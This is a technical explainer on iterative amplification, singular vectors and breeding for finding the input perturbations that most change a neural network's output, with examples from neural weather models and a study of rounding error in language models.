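# Finding sensitive input perturbations in trained neural networks by iterative amplification

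## What it means for a network to be sensitive in one direction

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training fixes those settings so that the function turns inputs into useful outputs, such as the pixels of a photograph into the name of an object, or a map of today's weather into a map of tomorrow's. Most small changes to a trained network's input usually have little effect on its output, but a few changes of the same size have a large effect. Finding those few shows where a small measurement error or deliberate alteration does the most damage.

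Iterative amplification is a family of methods for finding the directions in which a network is sensitive. A tester changes the input slightly, observes how the network transforms the change, scales the result back to a small size and repeats. Weather forecasters developed such methods in the 1990s for physics-based models, and researchers now also use them on neural networks.

### Perturbations and gain

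Suppose a network $f$ takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers as input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, so $n$ is 150,528. A perturbation $\delta$ is a small change added to $x$. Its direction is the pattern of the change (which values go up, which go down, and in what proportion). Its amplitude is its length, as measured by a norm, a rule that assigns one length to a list of numbers. The arithmetic below uses the most familiar norm, the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list. A perturbation of length 1 is a unit vector.

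The control run is the network's output for the unperturbed input, $f(x)$. The gain of a perturbation compares the change in the output with the change that caused it:

$$g(\delta)=\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

With a gain of 10, a perturbation of size 0.01 shifts the output by 0.1. If the gain is below 1, the output changes by less than the input did. Testers usually use several perturbations. A set of perturbations, or the set of runs started from them, is called an ensemble.

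### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

The gain depends on the input and on the perturbation's direction and amplitude, but for small enough perturbations it does not depend on amplitude. The Jacobian $J$ of a network at $x$ is the matrix of its first derivatives, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) starts from the approximation $f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J\delta$ to look for small perturbations that mislead image classifiers. This approximation turns the search for the most magnified perturbation into a matrix problem.

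Take a toy network with three inputs and three outputs whose Jacobian at one particular input is diag(10, 9, 1), the matrix with 10, 9 and 1 down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A perturbation of the first input alone has a gain of 10. For the second input alone the gain is 9, and for the third it is 1. A mixed perturbation of unit length, with components $a$, $b$ and $c$, has a squared gain of $100a^2+81b^2+c^2$. Since $a^2+b^2+c^2=1$, this is a weighted average of 100, 81 and 1, so no mixture can beat the first axis or do worse than the third. (The near tie between the first two axes makes the example less trivial than it looks. A tester who reports only the first has missed another that is nine-tenths as sensitive.)

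A random direction tends to have a fairly large gain here. Over all directions, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $c^2$ each average 1/3, so the mean squared gain is 182/3 and the root-mean-square gain is about 7.8. The perturbation that changes all three inputs equally has exactly this root-mean-square gain.

Any Jacobian can be made diagonal by choosing suitable perpendicular axes for the inputs and for the outputs. The input axes are the right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the gains along them, in decreasing order, are the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, defines the singular vectors one at a time. The first has the largest gain of any direction, and each later one has the largest gain among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

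There is an equivalent algebraic route, which Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, follow for the growth of forecast errors. Squaring the gain gives

$$\frac{\|J\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}=\frac{\delta^T J^T J\,\delta}{\delta^T\delta}$$

and the directions that matter are the eigenvectors of $J^TJ$, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. These are the singular vectors again, and the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. A singular vector has no preferred sign: $v_1$ and $-v_1$ have the same gain under the Jacobian, so two searches that return exactly opposite patterns have found the same thing.

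### Why random noise seldom finds the worst direction

With three inputs, random testing is nearly good enough, averaging 7.8 against a maximum of 10. With many inputs, it can fail badly for geometric reasons.

The overlap of two unit vectors is the absolute value of their dot product, which is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the vector is random, no axis is special, so each squared overlap averages $1/n$; the textbook chapter *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* gives this argument. A random direction therefore has a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with any given direction, including the leading singular vector.

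A random perturbation of $n$ input values typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the direction the tester wants. For $n=3$ that is 0.58. For an image with 150,000 input values it is 1/387, or 0.0026, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89.85 degrees. Drawing more random perturbations helps very little. The lecture notes *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* bound the chance of an overlap above $\varepsilon$ by a quantity that falls as $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 150,000 inputs, the chance of an overlap above even 0.02 is less than one in a trillion, and the best of a million random draws would typically reach about 0.013.

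A small overlap with the most sensitive direction does not lower the gain of random noise if the other directions are just as sensitive. The root-mean-square gain over random directions is $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2)/n}$, so if every singular value were 100, random noise would have a gain of 100 too. If instead one singular value is 100 and the other 149,999 are 0.1, random noise has a gain of about 0.28, some 360 times below the worst case.

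How close a network comes to that extreme has to be measured, but the shape of many networks favors it. A classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, so at most 1,000 of its singular values can differ from zero. Even if all 1,000 equaled 100, random noise would have a gain of only about 8. A neural weather model returns as many numbers as it takes in, so its number of outputs sets no such limit. Its inner layers may still be narrow. Winkler and Denhard note that the middle layers of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's neural weather model, have far fewer degrees of freedom than the weather maps that pass through them, which the two researchers interpret as compression that also removes noise.

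The same square root appears when measuring how much noise it takes to change a classifier's answer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that where the boundaries between classes are flat enough, random noise must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For the photographs they used, this factor was roughly 400. They also proved that if the tester looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{n/m}$. Searching a subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions reduces it to about 10, which suggests that even a restricted search is much more effective than repeated random sampling.

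A small response to random noise is also hard to interpret. The network may be insensitive to small perturbations in general, or the noise may have missed the directions in which it is sensitive. ECMWF describes the same ambiguity in weather forecasting. When randomly perturbed forecasts stay close together, the weather may be unusually predictable, or the perturbations may have missed the directions in which errors grow.

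### Amplification by repetition

A random perturbation usually contains a small component in the leading direction, which is enough to start from. Iterative amplification passes the perturbation through the network, which magnifies the sensitive part more than the rest, then scales the result back to its original size and repeats. In the toy network, equal components of 1 : 1 : 1 become 10 : 9 : 1 after one pass and 100 : 81 : 1 after two. By then the component along the insensitive third axis is only 1% of the first, while the second fades much more slowly because its gain is nearly as large as the first's.

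Even with many inputs, repetition can quickly make up for the poor start. Suppose the leading direction of a 150,000-input network has twice the gain of every other direction, and each pass keeps these directions separate, as in the toy network. The perturbation's component in the leading direction starts at about 1/387 the size of the rest and doubles relative to the rest at every pass. It is larger than the rest by the ninth pass, and more than 80 times as large after fifteen.

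This arithmetic assumes that the output can serve as the next input. That holds for a weather model, because tomorrow's map has the same format as today's, so breeding needs only forward runs. A classifier turns pixels into class scores, which can't serve as its next input. Power iteration therefore uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, to get from outputs back to inputs.

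### The two forecasting traditions

Weather forecasters came to these methods because they could run their models only a limited number of times. A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the estimate always contains errors. To learn how much those errors matter, a forecast centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting states. Each run takes a lot of computation, and the estimate can be wrong in a great many ways. The state of ECMWF's present model has on the order of a billion dimensions, while its main ensemble has 50 perturbed runs and a control run.

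The European centre first tried random noise. In 1979, Tony Hollingsworth added random perturbations about as large as the estimated errors, but the model's own smoothing rapidly wiped them out (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013, *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*). This was awkward because small errors in a chaotic system should grow.

*The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018) describes a result that Palmer took for a bug but that led him to a better method. In a simple atmospheric model, he found that perturbations grew more strongly on the more stable of two flows, as judged by their eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe patterns that keep their shape as they grow or decay. A perturbation that changes shape can grow for a while even if every such pattern decays. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but it turns the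 perturbation (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), a gain of about 10. This kind of growth shows up in the singular vectors but not in the eigenvectors.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built its ensemble on singular vectors and produced the first forecasts on 24 November 1992. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Molteni, Buizza and colleagues, 1996) describes a control forecast and 32 perturbed ones. Computing the singular vectors required an adjoint model, a second program that applies the transpose of the Jacobian. ECMWF had one because its new method of fitting the model to observations also needed it. According to Palmer, other operational centres did not have that option.

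The US National Meteorological Center began two weeks later, on 7 December, and gave its forecasters 14 predictions instead of one (Tracton and Kalnay, 1993). Some were forecasts from earlier starting times. The rest came from breeding, which runs the model with and without a perturbation, rescales the difference between the two runs, and uses it as the next perturbation. Toth and Kalnay devised the method, and their *Ensemble forecasting at NMC* (1993) reported preliminary results in which ensembles of just two bred forecasts did better than much larger random ones. Their explanation in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method* (1995) is that fast-growing errors occupy a far smaller space than random errors, which can point in about as many directions as the model has variables. After a few cycles, the growing part of almost any perturbation dominates.

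Bred vectors show which perturbations have been growing up to the present, while singular vectors show which will grow fastest over a chosen period ahead, currently 48 hours at ECMWF. Advocates of the two methods argued about this difference for years. Toth and Kalnay held that bred vectors resemble the real errors in the starting state more closely, and that breeding takes far less computation. Critics of singular vectors also objected that the result depends strongly on the norm. Palmer considers this a strength, because the norm can encode which errors in the starting state are likely. He objects that the plain rescaling in breeding does not imitate the way observations correct errors at some scales but not others. ECMWF still uses singular vectors in 2026, combined with perturbations from an ensemble of separately perturbed estimates of the starting state.

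Researchers have since applied both approaches to neural networks. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) applied bred vectors to a neural weather model, and Winkler and Denhard computed approximate singular vectors for Pangu-Weather using only forward runs. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that iterative attacks on image classifiers also produce perturbations that line up strongly with the dominant singular vectors of the network's Jacobian.

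## Choosing the output, the norm, the amplitude and the number of steps

A gain is a ratio of two lengths, and the tester decides how to measure both. The tester also decides how large the perturbation should be and how many times to amplify it. These choices affect which direction comes out as the most sensitive, so two people can correctly search the same network at the same input and report different directions.

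### Which part of the output to measure

The simplest choice is to measure the change in the whole output. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020) does this with a network that predicts one quantity, the geopotential (roughly, the height) of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface over the Northern Hemisphere. All its outputs share a unit, so it makes sense to add up their squares. For a network that forecasts many quantities over the whole globe, the search may find a perturbation that causes a large change in a place or variable the user isn't interested in.

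Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, looked for the errors in today's weather map that would most disturb a five-day typhoon forecast. They could not differentiate the storm's track directly, so they measured the energy of the forecast change inside a box of 10 by 10 degrees around the place where FuXi, a neural weather model, forecast the storm to be. This energy is usually large when the storm has moved, but it also changes when the storm weakens without leaving its track. A tester who uses a stand-in like this should therefore check the real quantity afterwards, as Pu and colleagues did. Their perturbation for Typhoon Chanthu moved the storm more than 1,400 km by day five.

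If the output is a single number, one backward pass finds the most sensitive direction for small perturbations, without any iteration. This works because the Jacobian has only one row, the gradient, and every direction perpendicular to the gradient has a gain of zero. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used as the output the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours into a forecast of the 2010 storm Xynthia. They computed the gradient within minutes on a single CPU.

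The choice of output matters, and there is often no single right one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes how Kleist and Morgan (2005) examined a badly forecast American snowstorm using several outputs, including the forecast error, the low-level rotation of the air and its vertical motion.

For a classifier, the natural output to choose is the margin, the score of the winning class minus the score of the runner-up. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The gain of the whole list of scores can mislead, because adding 1 to each of 1,000 class scores changes the output by about 32 in the Euclidean norm but leaves the label unchanged. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same margin for language models, where the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A third class can overtake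 both of the first two, so the tester should recompute the margin after each round.

A loss measures how wrong the output is, so it requires a known right answer. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, added up the absolute differences between a forecast and the weather that followed, over chosen variables and a chosen region. Maximizing such a loss differs from looking for the largest change, because a perturbation that corrects an already wrong forecast can have a large gain and still lower the loss. Following the gradient downhill finds such corrections. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used this method to correct the starting state of GraphCast, another neural weather model, and cut ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Perkan and his co-authors note that the absolute difference has no derivative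 at zero, so a squared difference may work better where errors are small.

### Which norm makes unlike inputs comparable

Suppose a network takes a temperature in kelvins and a pressure in hectopascals and returns a wind speed. At one input, the wind speed rises by 2 m/s per kelvin and by 0.5 m/s per hectopascal. Under the Euclidean norm, the most sensitive direction is the gradient, (2, 0.5), which is mostly a temperature perturbation because it adds only a quarter of a hectopascal for every kelvin.

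If we now express the pressure in kilopascals, each of which is 10 hectopascals, the wind speed rises by 5 m/s per kilopascal, the gradient is (2, 5), and the "most sensitive" direction adds 25 hectopascals for every kelvin. The ratio of pressure to temperature is 100 times larger, although the network is the same. This factor is the square of the conversion factor of 10, because the unit affects both the derivative and the length of the perturbation.

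Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes this problem. If the standard deviation is 5 K for temperature and 10 hPa for pressure, the wind speed changes by 10 m/s per standard deviation of temperature and by 5 m/s per standard deviation of pressure. These figures don't depend on the units used for temperature and pressure.

| How the tester measures the inputs | m/s per unit of temperature | m/s per unit of pressure | hPa added per kelvin |
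|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvins and hectopascals, Euclidean norm | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Kelvins and kilopascals, Euclidean norm | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard deviations, Euclidean norm | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviations, maximum norm | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The last row uses the maximum norm, in which the length of a perturbation is the size of its largest entry. Pazó, Rodríguez and López (2011), in *Maximizing the statistical diversity of an ensemble of bred vectors*, define it as one end of a family of norms that includes the Euclidean norm. When the output is a single number, the best perturbation under the maximum norm changes every input by the largest amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of the output's derivative with respect to that input. This norm suits tests in which no single pixel may change noticeably. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, a perturbation with a maximum norm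 of 0.01 can have a Euclidean length of 3.9, so gains under the two norms are not comparable.

Many networks already take standardised inputs, and Scher and Messori used the Euclidean norm on theirs. But inputs can be standardised in different ways. Baño-Medina and colleagues used one standard deviation for each variable at each level, whereas Perkan and colleagues computed a separate one for nearly every variable at every point on the map. With the second method, a change of one kelvin adds more to the norm where the temperature hardly varies.

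Derivatives with respect to standardised and physical inputs are also easy to mix up. *Ensembles of Neural Surrogates for Parametric Sensitivity in Ocean Modeling* (2025) avoids this by putting the conversion steps inside the function being differentiated. Baño-Medina and colleagues took derivatives in physical units and multiplied each one by the square of the change in that variable over the forecast. The squaring is the same correction as in the example above: multiplying the gradient (2, 0.5) by the squared standard deviations, 25 and 100, gives (50, 50), or one hectopascal per kelvin.

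Weather researchers often prefer to weigh the variables by energy. Winkler and Denhard call total energy the most natural choice and add up, over all grid points,

$$\frac12\left(u^2+v^2+\frac{c_p}{T_r}T^2\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the wind perturbations, $T$ is the temperature perturbation, $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air (1005.7 J per kg and kelvin) and $T_r$ is a reference temperature of 270 K. One kelvin therefore counts as much as 1.9 m/s of wind. The full formula has a surface-pressure term, which the two researchers drop because it is very small. Energy grows with the square of the perturbation, so the length is its square root, and four times the energy means twice the amplitude.

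*AviaSafe* (2026), which presents a neural model for forecasting clouds dangerous to aircraft, adds a humidity term to the norm. With its constants, one gram of water vapour per kilogram of air counts as much as 4.8 m/s of wind. Pu and colleagues leave humidity out of the norm because neural weather models still handle it poorly, and they also don't perturb it. Omitting humidity from the norm requires leaving it unperturbed, because otherwise a humidity perturbation of any size would have length zero and infinite gain.

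If the norm has very uneven weights, rescaling a perturbation to the same nominal amplitude can make it tiny at some moments and large at others. Pazó and colleagues consider a chaotic system of equivalent sites and a norm that multiplies the square of the first site's value by 100. When the perturbation is concentrated at that site, its measured length is ten times as large, so rescaling shrinks it ten times as much.

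The input and the output can be measured with different norms. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026), a study of tropical cyclone forecasts, uses one norm for the starting perturbation and measures its later effect by kinetic energy alone. This is valid, but a gain of 1 then no longer separates growth from decay.

### How large the perturbation should be

For a unit vector $v$ and an amplitude $h$,

$$\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x)}{h}=Jv+\frac{h}{2}q+\dots$$

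where $q$ contains the second derivatives of the network along $v$. The first term is what the tester wants. The second is an error that shrinks in proportion to $h$, so it seems that the amplitude should be as small as possible.

Rounding error sets a lower limit. Float32, the common 32-bit number format, keeps about seven significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding $10^{-10}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses the standard model of such arithmetic, in which every addition or multiplication has a relative error of up to $\epsilon$, the machine precision. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives a bound for the resulting error in a function's output. Apart from much smaller terms, it is

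$$\epsilon\left(L\|x\|+\|f(x)\|\right)$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the gain. The first part comes from rounding the input and the second from rounding the result.

To measure a gain, we run the network twice and divide the difference between the outputs by the amplitude $h$, which also divides the rounding error from both runs by $h$. With $\epsilon=6\times10^{-8}$, a gain of at most 10, and an input and output of length 100, each run can be off by about $6.6\times10^{-5}$. This changes the measured gain by at most 0.013 at an amplitude of 0.01, but can change it by about 130 at an amplitude of $10^{-6}$, which is too much to measure a gain of 10. A deep network also rounds at every layer in between, so its real error can be larger.

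The tester can check for both problems by halving the amplitude, keeping the direction, and seeing whether the gain stays about the same. Suppose that a perturbation of amplitude $a$ changes the output by $10a+50a^2$. The gain is 15 at an amplitude of 0.1, 12.5 at 0.05 and 10.5 at 0.01. Further halving barely changes it, so the tester can stop there. If the gain instead starts to double with each halving, the output difference has stopped shrinking and consists mostly of rounding error. If the gain drops to exactly zero, rounding has removed the perturbation. A good amplitude is small enough that halving it barely changes the gain, but large enough to avoid these rounding effects.

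A second check is to apply equal perturbations of opposite sign, as *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024) recommends for ocean and atmosphere models. If the response is linear, the two output changes are equal and opposite. Baño-Medina and colleagues found nearly opposite changes in the winds of Xynthia after 36 hours, peaking at +70 and −70 m²/s² of kinetic energy, and concluded that growth was close to linear. This check can miss a response that levels off equally in both directions, which halving the perturbation would reveal.

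A tester who wants to know what real measurement errors can do needs perturbations as large as those errors, even if the response is no longer linear. The most sensitive direction may then depend on the amplitude, which it would not in a linear system. When Pu and colleagues allowed eight times as much perturbation energy, or 2.8 times the amplitude, the best perturbation for Typhoon Chanthu spread from within about 600 km of the storm to western China. The storm's displacement after five days rose from under 400 km to about 1,600 km.

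The amplitude also depends on how many inputs the tester perturbs. Winkler and Denhard used an amplitude of 500, or about 0.14 for each of 13 million variables. They suggest using 0.1 to 0.6 times the distance between two nearby weather states, such as two short forecasts for the same moment.

### What rounding error did in two language models

Islam and his co-authors studied what happens when the amplitude is too small. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in Float32. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they perturbed these embeddings. They used the last hidden state as the output, which is the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. The text that a user sees also depends on how the software samples from those scores.

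Llama's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the leading singular value was 615.3, the second 386.9, the fiftieth 31.1 and the last about $3\times10^{-9}$. At a perturbation size of 0.1, growth through the layers broadly followed the singular values. The leading singular vector grew most, and directions with small singular values grew much less. At a size of $10^{-10}$, singular vectors from all parts of the spectrum, single coordinates and a random direction grew alike and reached very large gains in the later layers, so iterative amplification can't work at that size.

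To see where the large gains came from, Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in microscopic steps and compared each output with the previous one. They used 100 prompts for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS from each of two collections, TruthfulQA (general-knowledge questions) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The median change was exactly zero because rounding removed most of the steps, but the mean gain per step was 8.8 million and 3.8 million for Llama on the two collections, and about 260,000 and 680,000 for GPT-OSS. Occasionally a step pushed some number to the next value that Float32 can represent, and the output jumped. These jumps were small (the largest total drift in their results is about 0.015), but the gain is the jump divided by the step, and the steps were far smaller still.

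They also measured how far a perturbation could go along each of the 4,096 singular vectors before the output changed at all. The average distance was $9\times10^{-11}$, and it typically varied only about threefold, although the singular values ran from 615 to almost zero. Within the plane of the two leading singular vectors, it varied about fourfold, from $1.8\times10^{-11}$ to $7.0\times10^{-11}$. This threshold depends largely on the number format. The problem occurred at larger perturbations in the coarser BFloat16 format and at much smaller ones in the finer Float64 format, but neither format removed it. A tester who switches formats should therefore repeat the halving test.

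In one of their measurements, a single estimate of the gain came out above 900, although no direction can have a gain above 615.3 under the Jacobian. An estimate above this limit is a useful warning sign. They then added random perturbations of about $10^{-9}$ to both the perturbed and the unperturbed input and averaged the outputs. With 10 samples the estimate fell to about 600, and by 100 samples it had settled there. Ten samples take 20 forward runs instead of 2, so using a larger amplitude takes less computation where the response is still linear.

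These rounding effects rarely matter for the model's choice of token. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt collection, the smallest margin during the microscopic steps equalled the average margin to four decimal places. The effects can matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and his co-authors constructed an input at which Llama's two best tokens had almost equal scores, then mapped the higher-scoring token on a grid with a spacing of $10^{-10}$. It differed between neighbouring points 15 to 16% of the time. Two models are weak evidence for the paper's claim that the behaviour is universal, but ordinary rounding explains the behaviour, so any deep network in Float32 should show something similar at small enough amplitudes.

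### How many rounds to run and how long a window to use

The number of rounds depends mainly on the gap between the two largest singular values. If each round works as it did in the toy network, the second component shrinks relative to the first by a factor of $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. Starting from equal components, bringing the second down to 1% of the first takes

$$k=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)}$$

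rounds. For the toy network, with 10 and 9, that is 44 rounds. Power iteration with backpropagation applies both $J$ and its transpose in each round, which squares the ratio and halves the number to 22. For the Llama prompt above, with 615.3 and 386.9, it would take only 5.

The tester doesn't know the singular values in advance, so has to watch for convergence. The gain alone isn't enough to judge this because it settles before the direction does. With singular values of 10 and 9 and equal starting components, the gain after ten forward rounds is 9.9, within about 1% of its maximum, while the perturbation is still 19 degrees away from the leading singular vector. It is safer to stop when the overlap between successive perturbations, ignoring sign, stays close to 1. Pu and colleagues ran a fixed 200 rounds of a gradient-based search and checked that their target had almost stopped rising.

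When a model takes its own output as input, the tester must also choose a window, which is the number of model steps between adding the perturbation and measuring its effect. The window should match the period the tester cares about. When Pu and colleagues compared windows from 12 to 120 hours, each perturbation displaced the typhoon most at the end of its own window. The perturbation for the 24-hour window was concentrated near the storm's centre, and its effect on the track faded after about two days. The one for the 120-hour window stretched from the western Pacific to western China. Perkan and colleagues saw a similar spread for Hurricane Ian. Up to eight days ahead, the forecast error was sensitive mainly to winds over the Caribbean, but at 10 and 12 days the sensitive regions reached the Pacific, Asia and Europe.

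The choice of window may matter less if the aim is a good ensemble rather than one particular event. Scher and Messori tried windows of 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours and found hardly any effect on the average error of their forecasts. The window had more effect on how well the ensemble's spread tracked its error, and 24 hours was best by that measure for most forecast lengths.

Long windows make it harder to stay in the linear range. A perturbation that grows by 20% per step is about 1,470 times as large after 40 steps, so an amplitude that passes the halving test over one step may fail it over 40, and the test has to cover the whole window. To stay in the linear range, Winkler and Denhard advise cutting long windows into shorter pieces. The corresponding setting in breeding is the time between rescalings. Pazó and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference as long as it was shorter than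 a perturbation's doubling time.

Backpropagation also needs more memory as the number of steps grows, because it has to go back through every step. GraphCast advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day window means 40 passes through the network. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) lists more GPU memory, a smaller model, or a gradual extension of the window as the options for longer forecasts. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) widens the window in stages up to ten days and starts each stage from the previous stage's solution. That study looks for input changes that reduce the forecast error, but a search for the most damaging perturbation can use the same staging.

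## Breeding perturbations with forward passes only

Backpropagating through 40 forecast steps takes a lot of memory, and a tester who can only send inputs to a network and read its outputs can't backpropagate at all. Breeding avoids both problems because it needs only forward runs.

### The algorithm

Toth and Kalnay designed breeding for a weather centre whose model already made short forecasts around the clock. *Ensemble forecasting at NMC* presents it as one extra six-hour forecast. *Ensemble Forecasting at NCEP and the Breeding Method* (Toth and Kalnay, 1997) reports that by March 1994 the centre was running seven separate breeding cycles, which contributed to 17 global forecasts a day.

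Suppose the network $f$ turns each state into the next one, the control states are $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, and the tester has chosen an amplitude $A$. Starting with $k=0$, the steps are:

1. Add a perturbation $\delta_0$ of amplitude $A$ to the first control state $x_0$. Random noise will do.
2. Run the network from both states, which gives $f(x_k+\delta_k)$ and $f(x_k)$.
3. Subtract the control run: $d_k=f(x_k+\delta_k)-f(x_k)$.
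4. Rescale the difference to the original amplitude: $\delta_{k+1}=A\,d_k/\|d_k\|$. The gain in this round is $\|d_k\|/A$.
5. Add $\delta_{k+1}$ to the next control state $x_{k+1}$, increase $k$ by one and go back to step 2.

The next control state can come from new data or from the network's own forecast. A weather centre uses its new estimate of the atmosphere, which includes the latest observations. Toth and Kalnay also allow states from a long model run, so a tester without new data can set $x_{k+1}=f(x_k)$. To study one particular input, the tester can keep $x$ the same in every round.

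None of these steps needs a derivative. For a small amplitude, $d_k$ is close to $J_k\delta_k$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian at $x_k$. Each round therefore multiplies the perturbation by the Jacobian without computing the matrix itself, and after $k$ rounds

$$\delta_k\propto J_{k-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,\delta_0$$

This matters for large networks because their Jacobians can be too big to store. A weather model with 77 million inputs and as many outputs has a Jacobian with about $6\times10^{15}$ entries.

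The growing parts of the perturbation increase relative to the decaying parts in every round, so almost any starting noise turns towards the leading Lyapunov vector. In *Are Bred Vectors the Same as Lyapunov Vectors?*, Kalnay, Corazza and Cai write that bred vectors are identical to Lyapunov vectors if the amplitude is infinitesimal and the breeding time is infinitely long. In practice the amplitude is finite and the breeding time is a few days, and they argue that the resulting differences are an advantage.

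Each round costs two forward runs, or only one if the control run already exists, and any number of bred vectors can share a control run. One variant runs the network from $x_k+\delta_k$ and $x_k-\delta_k$ and uses half the difference:

$$d_k=\tfrac12\left[f(x_k+\delta_k)-f(x_k-\delta_k)\right]$$

The error from the second derivatives then cancels, so the result stays closer to $J_k\delta_k$ at the same amplitude. If the tester is already running an ensemble of such opposite pairs, this variant needs no extra forward passes.

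In the US model, the growth rate levelled off at a factor of about 1.6 per day after three or four days of breeding. A tester can watch for the same levelling off to decide when to stop. The overlap between successive perturbations also works as a stopping test if the input is fixed, but it works poorly if the control state changes, because the sensitive directions change with it. Toth and Kalnay found almost no correspondence between bred vectors for dates only two days apart.

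Step 4 multiplies the whole perturbation by one number, which changes its amplitude but not its direction. Breeding therefore depends much less on the norm than a search for singular vectors does. Kalnay and her co-authors report that two quite different norms, one based on the flow and one on its rotation, gave indistinguishable bred vectors in a simplified atmospheric model. The norm starts to matter if the amplitude is large enough to make the response nonlinear, or if the tester rescales different parts of the perturbation by different factors.

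### Why a large amplitude filters out fast, small-scale growth

Some instabilities grow quickly but stop growing while they are still small. The standard atmospheric example is convection, the rising of warm air that produces thunderstorms. A convective disturbance can grow many times over within hours, but it soon reaches its full size, which is small compared with a storm system a thousand kilometres wide. The storm system grows more slowly and for much longer.

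The breeding amplitude can determine which direction the algorithm returns. Suppose a perturbation has a fast part that grows tenfold per round until it reaches a size of 0.1, and a slow part that grows by a factor of 1.5 per round and has no limit in the relevant range. If we breed at an amplitude of 0.001, starting from equal parts, the fast part never reaches its limit between rescalings, and after three rounds it is about 300 times as large as the slow part. If we breed at an amplitude of 10, the fast part can't exceed 0.1 while the slow part grows to about 15, so the fast part makes up under 1% of the total after each rescaling.

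This is roughly what happened in the US weather model. Kalnay and colleagues report that perturbations of 1 to 10 metres in the height of a pressure surface, comparable to the errors in the starting state, grew by a factor of about 1.5 per day. Perturbations of 1 centimetre grew ten times faster, and tropical convection dominated them. The centimetre-scale result is correct, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know how errors of several metres affect next week's weather.

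In *Separating fast and slow modes in coupled chaotic systems*, Peña and Kalnay (2004) tested this filter on two coupled copies of the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of chaos, with one copy ten times slower and ten times larger than the other. When forecasts started from slightly different states, their differences stopped growing within a few hundred time steps in the fast copy and after about 8,000 in the slow copy. The bred vectors followed the fast copy when they were rescaled to an amplitude of 1 every 5 time steps, and the slow copy when they were rescaled to an amplitude of 100 every 50 steps.

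The fast copy dominated the growth rates of the Lyapunov and singular vectors at both settings. Those vectors come from the linearised equations, in which growing perturbations never saturate, so changing the amplitude cannot filter any of them out.

Peña and Kalnay changed the amplitude and the rescaling interval together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In a second, more strongly coupled system, they found that above an amplitude of 20 the slow growth looked the same regardless of the interval. But a large amplitude isn't enough when fast disturbances are as large as the slow ones. A longer interval then helps, because it gives the fast disturbances time to stop growing. Pazó and colleagues found that the interval hardly matters below a perturbation's doubling time, which doesn't contradict this because they studied systems without such separate time scales.

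Likewise, the rounding jumps that Islam and colleagues found in language models make up a negligible part of the output difference at a larger amplitude.

At a large amplitude, the bred vector no longer describes the response to very small perturbations. A tester who wants to approximate the leading Lyapunov vector should breed at an amplitude that passes the halving test. At any larger amplitude, the tester should report the amplitude with the gain.

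### Breeding in neural weather models

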